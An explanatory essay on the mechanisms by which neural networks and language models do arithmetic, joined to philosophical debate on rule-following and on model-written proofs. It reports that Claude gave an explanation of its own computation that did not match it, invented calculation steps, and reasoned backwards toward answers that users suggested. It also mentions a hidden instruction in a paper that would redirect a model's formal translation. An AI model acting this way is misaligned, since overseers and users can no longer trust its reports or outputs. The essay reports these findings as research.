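The most complete explanation of a network's arithmetic comes from a very small network that does addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. So 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A network can easily memorise that many answers, so the argument that ruled out a lookup table for fifty-digit products doesn't apply.

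Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums without giving it any rule. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

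Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175°, and 71 is about 226°. Turning through both angles gives 401°, which is the same direction as 41°, the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle has the same effect.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles A and B using the school formulas

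cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

These have the same form as the product of two Gaussian integers, (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, because multiplying such numbers also adds their angles.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k says how many times faster than the basic clock a dial turns, and αₖ is the weight given to that dial. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, its largest possible value. A single slow dial would not be reliable, though. With k = 1, the right answer 13 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five faster dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 55 + 71 come out like this:

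| k | c = 13 | c = 14 | c = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

Each dial on its own gives some wrong answers a high score, but these answers differ from dial to dial. No other wrong answer has a higher combined score than 29, which still scores far below the correct answer, 13.

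The evidence for this account is unusually good. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each responded mostly to one of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five from the network's output increased its errors considerably. Removing all the other frequencies instead reduced its average error (the "loss") by 70%, so those frequencies had been adding to the error.

### From memorising to generalising

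Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well the network did on its training sums without the five frequencies, which shows how much it was relying on memorised answers. They also measured how well it did with only those frequencies, which shows how far the rotation circuit had developed.

Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its training sums, and removing the five frequencies did not affect its answers to them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the rotation circuit formed. The network still got its training sums right but came to depend on the five frequencies to do so. Its results on new sums hardly changed. In the last phase, up to about 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and only then did it start to get new sums right, an apparently sudden improvement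 that completed a long, gradual change.

The network changed because of weight decay, a penalty during training for having large weights. The rotation circuit gives the same answers as the memorised table with smaller weights, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity, the network never generalised. When the researchers trained it on enough of the sums, it improved on those sums and on new ones together, with no long delay.

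Anyone who tested this network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although it had already learned most of the general method. People can also learn something before their answers show it, as Siegler's pupils did with decimals.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that, if researchers change the training settings, networks can learn to do modular addition with circuits quite different from the rotation circuit. Two networks with perfect scores can therefore work differently inside, like two pupils who use different methods for 98 × 102. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights, and of the whole sequence from memorising to generalising.

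### Heuristics and helices

A network trained only on modular addition is very different from a chatbot. Nikankin and colleagues studied four general language models with 6 to 70 billion weights and found that they calculate in a much less orderly way.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers. Most of them acted as simple heuristics. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. This helps with 226 − 68, but it leaves 31 candidates. If a second neuron favours results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a third neuron with a different range could pick out 158. Other neurons responded to the size of one of the numbers, or to two identical numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to heuristics of these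 kinds. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. The heuristics already produced most of the correct answers early in training and, unlike the rotation circuit, did not replace an earlier method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models of the same kind, which represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in the shape of a spiral staircase, or helix. As a number gets larger, its position moves along a line and also goes round several circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The models seem to add by rotating around these circles, much as the small network does. To add 36 and 59, for example, six tenths of a turn and nine tenths of a turn on the circle of 10 make one and a half turns, which is where the numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle of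 100, the two rotations make 95 hundredths of a turn. There, 95 is very close to 94 and 96, but it is farther from them on the other circles.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the hidden state for that number with an artificial one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This moved the model towards the right answer almost as strongly as inserting the real hidden state did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix explained some other tasks less well, including multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

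These two accounts may be more alike than they sound. A neuron that helps to turn a helix will be active for some ranges of numbers and some final digits, so it will look like a heuristic to anyone who studies it alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled individual neurons this way. But the result is arguably too unreliable to call a procedure, at least in the older models. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%.

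A single pass through the layers also has limits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reads off the provisional answers of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model, after each of its 44 layers. Numbers appeared among these answers early on, but for larger sums the correct answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40. With three numbers, as in 75 + 16 − 48, the model was right at most 12% of the time. In 62% of these problems, the attention heads appeared to have brought at most one of the numbers to the final token. Someone using Levesque's pamphlet would simply repeat the procedure for the third number, but a model can do that only by writing down the first result and continuing from there.

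### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, calculates 36 + 59. They broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped how the features affect one another.

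"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that run at the same time when a model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

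The second path relies on a memorised table for adding single digits, as most people's addition does, but the model finds the tens digit differently. In the school method, 6 + 9 = 15 produces a 1 to carry, so the tens digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The model gets the 9 from its estimate instead, somewhat like a shopper who thinks "ninety-something, ending in 5".

The last-digit feature also turned up in texts that don't look like sums. One was a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model used its addition features to predict the year. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of an addition. It also shows that the model, unlike Hauser's pocket calculator, can recognise that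 a problem calls for addition without being told.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They traced the computation in a more readable copy of the model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and then checked their main conclusions on the original.

### Asking the model how it did it

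When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

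People may be just as wrong as the model about how they add 3 + 2, if the counting account is right. Psychologists still disagree about that account, whereas researchers could check how the model adds.

The model's explanation misdescribed how it had done the sum, but it was a good reason why 36 + 59 is 95. Newton, by contrast, calculated correctly in his dice problem and then gave a reason that didn't hold. On the ability account, being able to explain carrying counts in the model's favour, whatever happened inside it. Skemp recommended talking to pupils as the best way to find out what method they were using, but a teacher who tried this with the model would have been told the wrong method.

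A model's account of how it calculated is sometimes true. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that Claude had written down. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, its answer sometimes described a calculation of which Anthropic found no trace. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead there, as many pupils have done after seeing the answer at the back of the book.

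### Digits, words and code

If a model used one circuit for "3 + 4", another for three apples and four apples, and a third for the same sum in a program, it would be hard to say that it had a general grasp of addition. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for such differences in three Llama models. They presented the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important neurons for each format separately.

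The most important neurons were largely the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping between 100 and 500 shared neurons in each of the later layers preserved nearly all of the performance. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. However, the neurons didn't always have exactly the same function in each format, and on average only 30.6% of them matched the same set of heuristics in all three.

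Even so, accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

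Naganna and colleagues conclude that when the model fails, it is using the same circuit in the wrong state, rather than a different circuit. That is plausible, but the copying experiment is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. The copied neurons came from the later layers, and in most of these a simple classifier can already read the answer from the model's activity, so copying the neurons may largely amount to copying the answer. The result shows that the same neurons deliver the answer whether the question is in words, symbols or code, but not what went wrong earlier, when the model had to turn the words into a sum.

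### Tracing answers back to the training text

Circuits show how a model arrives at an answer, but not what it learned the method from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents had made a model's answers more likely.

The obvious way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an estimate called an influence function:

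influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error on document x, f is the log-probability of its answer, and H describes the curvature of the training error as a function of the weights. The formula estimates how slightly more emphasis on the document in training would have shifted the weights, and how much that shift would have raised the probability of the answer.

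They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million of the documents that both had learned from. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were easy and involved calculations like (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and, for the larger model, simple equations.

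The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents in the sample that had not ranked as influential.

Text that showed a method did rank highly. The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) has slope 9/3 = 3. Documents with this formula, or with code that calculates the slope, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not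 show this pattern.

So on these problems the models were probably using a method they had learned from worked examples and general descriptions, rather than recalling answers. Most people learn to calculate a slope the same way. This doesn't settle whether the models knew why the method works, since a pupil with instrumental understanding in Skemp's sense has also learned from documents that show a formula in use.

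The models might have relied on rare documents that contain the answers but were not among the 5 million sampled from the training text. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they cannot rule it out. They also left out the later stages of training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) has since applied influence functions to the worked solutions that developers use in one of those stages, including their individual steps and tokens.

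Later research has made the method look less reliable. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier evidence that influence scores depend largely on surface structure, and warns that a document may rank highly because of an incidental feature it shares with the question. A formula for a slope and a question about a slope, for example, share much of their notation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple word matching does better than methods of this family on some tests and worse on others. The control questions partly address this worry, as does a check in which Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

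More direct support comes from experiments that change a model's training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract procedural data first, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved the later learning, even though the abstract data contained no facts about the world.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz examine what findings like these imply about understanding. They start from the idea, found in Kvanvig and Grimm, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation.

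The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model has a single feature that responds to the same thing in many forms. The main example is a feature in an earlier Claude model for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in different languages, and when researchers turned it up to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 would be a modest arithmetical example.

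Understanding of the state of the world comes next. It connects features into facts and tracks changes in them. The evidence cited for it comes from a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activity. When they altered its internal record of a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

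The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the modulo 113 network. They argue that its circuit meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unites thousands of sums under one principle and gives correct answers to new ones.

Putting this network in the top tier is odd, because on the ability account it understands very little. It cannot take in a different modulus, count, notice that a question about clocks calls for modular addition, or say why its method works. The network certainly contains the principle that unites the sums, but it was Nanda and colleagues who could state it, check it and recognise it elsewhere. The tiers are more useful for describing how a model has organised a particular piece of knowledge than for ranking how much it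 understands.

Beckmann and Queloz add that such understanding is "crystallized", because the circuit is fixed once training ends. They contrast it with working out a new rule on the spot, as in the ARC puzzles, where the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new case. Models did poorly on these puzzles at the time but have since become much better at them.

### Is a mixture of methods peculiar to machines?

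Beckmann and Queloz argue that models can understand, but that they work in a strange way. A large model has enough capacity to keep memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general circuits side by side, and it runs many of them at once with little central control. They call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

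Merullo and colleagues separated the weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group stopped models from reciting memorised text and made them worse at answering factual questions from memory, but left most of their logical reasoning intact. Researchers have also found a circuit that handles the form of a logical argument correctly, but other mechanisms override it when the argument's content is implausible.

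People use a mixture of methods too. Preschoolers, for example, recall some sums and count out others. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but they think people differ in that they can override their shortcuts and try to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible, whereas models don't aim for that economy.

This describes a good mathematician well, but not Benny, with his huge collection of rules, or the pupils who switched methods between nearly identical fraction problems. A small number of people created most of the economy in human mathematics over many centuries, and everyone else gets it from textbooks.

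Neural networks are also under pressure to economise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, led Nanda and colleagues' network to replace thousands of memorised sums with one circuit. The pressure is weaker in larger models because they have more capacity, but it is still present.

Expert mathematicians rely on being able to override a shortcut, and this ability is a better candidate for a real difference between people and models. In the circuits described here, the paths simply add up, and nothing checks the result. But in nearly all of these studies, the model answered at once, without writing anything down. An adult who answers 3 + 2 in under a second doesn't check the result either. People mostly override their habits when they have time to look again. A model's nearest equivalent is a long chain of thought, in which the DeepSeek model did learn to check its work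 and try other approaches. Tracing the circuits behind a whole chain of thought is much harder. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

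## What makes a person or a machine count as following the rule of addition?

Nobody has worked out more than a finite number of sums, but the rule of addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The numbers he wrote up to 1000 fit both his rule and his teacher's.

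Saul Kripke made this into a general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

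All the sums she has done have the same answer under quus as under addition. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has a largest number they have added, and the sceptic can move the cut-off beyond it. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her should make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

The sceptic disputes only that the woman means addition by "+", and questions neither arithmetic nor her memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, 125 is correct in two senses. It is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the right reply to "68 + 57" if she means addition. A good answer to the sceptic must identify what makes it true that she means addition and explain why she *should* say 125, not just predict that she will.

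A person's past answers can't show whether she is following addition or Kripke's "quus", a function that agrees with addition on every sum she has done but differs on some larger ones. A language model's training data also fits both kinds of function, and some models do end up with something like quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models trained on additions only up to a certain length. The models were almost perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Several remedies from earlier research extended the range, some considerably, but did not eliminate the collapse.

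### Rules that need interpreting

The woman might object that she learned a method, not just examples. To add 68 and 57, she counts out a heap of 68 marbles and another of 57, pushes them together and counts them all. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she may always have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. The same objection applies to Levesque's pamphlet for adding columns of numbers, because somebody has to understand the words in its instructions.

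A related problem arises even when everybody agrees on what the rule is. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), described a tortoise who accepts two statements:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, so Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. Months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He agrees with every rule but never acts on one, and another rule won't help because he would have to act on that one as well.

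Language models can also be given a rule without following it. Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. To add 68 + 57 by this rule, a model adds the last digits, 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It then removes those digits and does the same with what is left, 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, which gives 125. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of these came with a correct sequence of steps. On 35-digit sums, its score fell to 39%.

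Barman and colleagues take such results as evidence that models have not mastered the rule. But the falling score alone is weak evidence. A solver who got each digit right 97.3% of the time, with independent slips, would get about 87% of five-digit sums right and 38% of 35-digit ones, which is close to Qwen's results. People who add long numbers also make slips. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, fits this explanation less well. It got 82% of the five-digit sums right, which implies about 25% at 35 digits, but it got none. Qwen's 66 correct answers without correct steps are stronger evidence. Like the pupil who knows a short cut and invents the working afterwards, it probably got those answers some other way.

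The philosopher John McDowell thinks the regress of rules comes from mistakenly assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. On his view, a competent adder adds without interpreting a rule. This seems right, and it means that a model can follow a rule for addition without having it written somewhere in its weights. But it doesn't explain why 125 would be right and 5 wrong if the adder gave either answer without hesitation.

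### What she would have answered

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Perhaps the woman meant addition because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her. Philosophers call such facts about what something would do its dispositions. A language model's dispositions are unusually exact, because its weights determine a probability for every possible answer to any sum that fits in its input.

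Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer to sums that contain them. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and "skaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers she could handle and 5 otherwise. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Likewise, he argues, she is disposed to add long numbers even though she will never get the chance.

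Paul Boghossian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, distinguishes a glass's disposition to break from a woman's supposed disposition to add numbers of any size. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently large numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has the ability to become world champion. This argument is less convincing for column addition, where longer sums need more paper and a longer life rather than a bigger brain. But anyone who says that she would carry on with the same method is assuming that there is a fact about which method she is using.

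Mistakes are a bigger problem. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function her answers fit, then she doesn't mean addition and 28 is correct. By this standard, Benny was also correct when he worked out .3 + .4 as .07. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed, and not, for instance, when they are drunk or exhausted, but Benny was clear-headed. In any case, knowing what answer someone will give doesn't establish what answer she should give.

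David Lewis offered a simpler reply to the sceptic. Someone who adds keeps doing the same thing as the numbers get larger, whereas someone who quadds has to do something different from 57 onwards. Unless something in the woman corresponds to that change, she means addition. James Shaw similarly argues that addition is the most regular way to continue from the answers that are clearly right.

Most people would probably answer the sceptic by appealing to regularity. Similarly, in the neural network that learned addition modulo 113, a penalty on large weights favoured one general circuit over thousands of memorised answers. But a large language model has room for many exceptions, so it is riskier to assume that it will go on in the same way. Regularity also doesn't show that a person is following the correct rule, since Benny's rule for decimals was perfectly regular but wrong.

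### Does finding the circuit settle it?

To compute quus, a network needs some component that responds differently to 56 and 57, and researchers could look inside the network, find that component and remove it. Knowledge of a circuit can therefore rule out many odd functions that a list of correct answers leaves open. The modular network has so few possible sums that researchers can run them all without looking inside.

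*The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it is 5. Testing can't rule out every such exception, because nobody can test every context in which a model might add 2 and 2. Examining the circuits inside a large model can't rule them all out either, because a circuit that researchers find in one setting may work differently in another.

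Kripke considered the idea that a person who adds is like an adding machine, and replied that machines break down. What counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine is for. Tanswell and Berg report that when they were writing, Google's calculator gave 0 instead of 1 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998, because of the way it handles large numbers. An engineer could describe the calculator as subtracting with occasional errors, or as flawlessly computing another function that matches subtraction for smaller numbers. Inspecting the circuits would not settle which description is right, because the circuits are the same on both. The 0 is an error because Google offers the calculator for subtraction and people use it to subtract.

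*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay from a philosophy course on AI, points out that in practice people manage without a philosophical guarantee that a rule is being followed. Teachers set exams and chip makers run tests, and both accept the results. The essay adds that a good explanation of how a model works would probably satisfy most people who doubt that it can learn rules. That seems true, but the explanation would only show whether the model's answers fit the rule, and the rule comes from the people who want to add.

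### Correction by other people

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also depends on other people. He stops looking for a fact about the woman alone and asks when we are entitled to say that she means addition. We are if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes look like slips in a procedure like ours. A grocer who regularly hands over the right number of apples passes this test, while someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57 does not. For a person who had lived alone since birth, there would be no difference between an answer being right and seeming right to that person.

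Blackburn objects that even humanity as a whole has done only finitely many sums, and they fit skaddition as well as addition. And if a lone person can't distinguish between what is right and what seems right to her, it isn't clear how a community could. These are good objections to the view that agreement determines what "plus" means. They are weaker against Kripke, who claims only that we go by agreement when we say what somebody means.

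By Kripke's test, good language models mean addition. They give the same answers we do to easy sums, and when they write out their working, it usually follows the school method. Claude didn't carry the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but we also judge whether people mean addition without inspecting their neurons.

Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, are more cautious. They compare the training algorithm to the adults who reward and correct a child, but ask whether a trained model really follows rules or only behaves as if it did, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity. Following a rule may require correcting oneself and resisting one's first inclination, a condition they take from Paul Horwich. They argue that a model revises an answer only when somebody prompts it to. This is no longer true of every model, since the DeepSeek model learned to go back over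 its own work.

Training gives a model a standard of right and wrong, but the standard depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever comes next in the text, even if the writer got the sum wrong. When a program later marks the model's answers, it will reject 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. Barman and colleagues note that people remain answerable to each other as they go on using a rule, whereas a model under test is judged only against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

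Users do correct models in new cases, but their corrections usually affect only the rest of the conversation, unless developers use them in later training. Correction also cannot be the only source of the standard, because a pupil or model that says 125 and switches to 5 as soon as somebody objects is following that person rather than the rule of addition.

### Can a language model's proof justify a theorem?

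Tanswell and Berg apply the quus problem to research mathematics. They imagine language models that are as reliable as anyone could wish. Even then, the models would have learned from finitely many examples, so they may be using a concept that has matched the mathematicians' concept in every case so far but will differ in the next. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's good record can make it very likely that a theorem is true, but can't provide a properly mathematical justification.

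The Miller–Rabin test is a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. The test makes a random choice in each round, and a number that is not prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time. The chance that such a number would pass fifty independent rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. This makes the test more reliable than many published proofs, but mathematicians don't regard it as a proof. Kenny Easwaran argues that this is because a proof must convince an expert by its steps alone, whereas someone who relies on the test must also trust that the choices were random.

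Mathematicians could check the model's proof, and Tanswell and Berg accept that a properly checked proof is as good as any other. But they think the hope of checking proofs of any real complexity this way is "largely a mirage". They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the thinking and a person watches for errors. People are bad at watching for errors and get worse as errors become rarer, so a more reliable model makes the checker's job harder.

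Experts are also used to human errors. When they referee a paper, they often look at the overall idea and trust the author with the routine parts. A model can go wrong in a routine part that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style makes the error harder to notice.

The other remedy is a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. But Tanswell and Berg argue that if a language model first has to translate the proof into Lean's language, the translation may be wrong. Lean may then reject the translation of a correct proof, or accept one in which the model has made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. Somebody who wanted undeserved credit could even hide an instruction in a paper for the model to translate an easier theorem. A person would have to check the translation, and would then be a reverse centaur again.

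### Do people have the same problem?

The most serious objection to this argument is that it seems to apply to people too. A mathematician has also seen only finitely many examples, so she might have learned a deviant concept that will only become apparent tomorrow. Tanswell and Berg reply that they are not sceptics, but think we have particular reasons to worry about models. People share a biology and a culture, and we know from long experience that they rarely learn deviant concepts and are easy to correct when they do. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and have already failed in strange and unpredictable ways.

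This is a good reason to trust a colleague more than an unfamiliar model. It doesn't solve Kripke's problem, since shared practice is finite too, but Tanswell and Berg don't need it to. They need a reason why model-written proofs could *never* provide mathematical justification, and shared practice doesn't provide one. If long experience of agreement entitles us to trust people, we could gain such experience with models. Tanswell and Berg began by imagining perfectly reliable models, so they can't rely on the mistakes of existing ones.

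That leaves shared biology and culture, which don't guarantee that people follow the same rule. Benny had both, and so did the pupils who kept the denominator when they multiplied fractions. Mathematicians agree largely because they have spent years learning from the same examples and correcting one another, and models get something similar from training. Tanswell and Berg do have a point about how quickly models change. A new model has new weights, so an old model's good record is weaker evidence about the new one than a mathematician's past work is about her next paper.

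Long proofs written by people are also hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that the mathematicians involved believe it contains many errors but trust that experts could fix them. For a short proof, such as the one about sums of two squares, it makes no difference to a careful reader whether a teacher or a model wrote it.

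Their case against computer checking is weakest when a person states the theorem in Lean and the model has to prove exactly that statement formally. Lean applies the definitions itself, so if the model used quus where the theorem uses plus, Lean would reject the proof wherever the difference mattered. A person then only has to check the theorem's statement, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

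Checking the statement still takes care, because Lean has its own quus-like functions. For natural numbers, which can't be negative, it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A reader who assumed that the minus sign meant ordinary subtraction could misread a theorem. But Lean, unlike the woman in Kripke's example, has a written definition that the reader can look up.

Tanswell and Berg could still say that anyone who accepts such a proof is trusting a machine. Philosophers argued about this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1977 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, and that part of it was really a computer experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that traditional proofs also rely on the empirical assumption that the people who did the calculations got them right.

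## What do altered problems reveal about models and people?

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised the answers can change the numbers. Someone who knows long multiplication can work out 97 × 103 as well as 98 × 102, whether the question is about marbles or chairs. This test catches the likely wrong rules, though not every strange one that Kripke's sceptic could think of. Researchers test language models in the same way. They take problems a model can solve, change the names, numbers or symbols, or add an irrelevant sentence, and see whether the score drops.

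Altered problems can be harder than the originals, even for someone who knows the method. Larger numbers involve more digits and more carrying, so people who can add make more mistakes with them, and unfamiliar notation slows everybody down. A drop in performance is therefore evidence that a solver lacks the method only if it is larger than the drop expected from someone who has it.

### Questions the model has seen before

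The original score can also be misleading. GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems from 2021, became a standard test for language models. Developers train models on text from the web, where these problems and their solutions are available. If the training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, a model can score well by recall, like a pupil who has seen the exam paper. A lower score on new problems may then mean only that the original score was too high.

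For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new set of problems, GSM1k, to find out how much contamination mattered. The writers saw examples from GSM8K and wrote new problems of similar difficulty. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and how often people solved the problems. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Scale Labs, which created the set, published only 50 of the problems to keep the rest out of training data.

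The more likely a model was to reproduce problems from GSM8K, the more its score tended to drop on the new set, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that some models had partly memorised GSM8K. But the best models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets, as people did. All the models could solve new problems to some extent. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it wasn't the main reason models could do school mathematics.

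### New names and numbers

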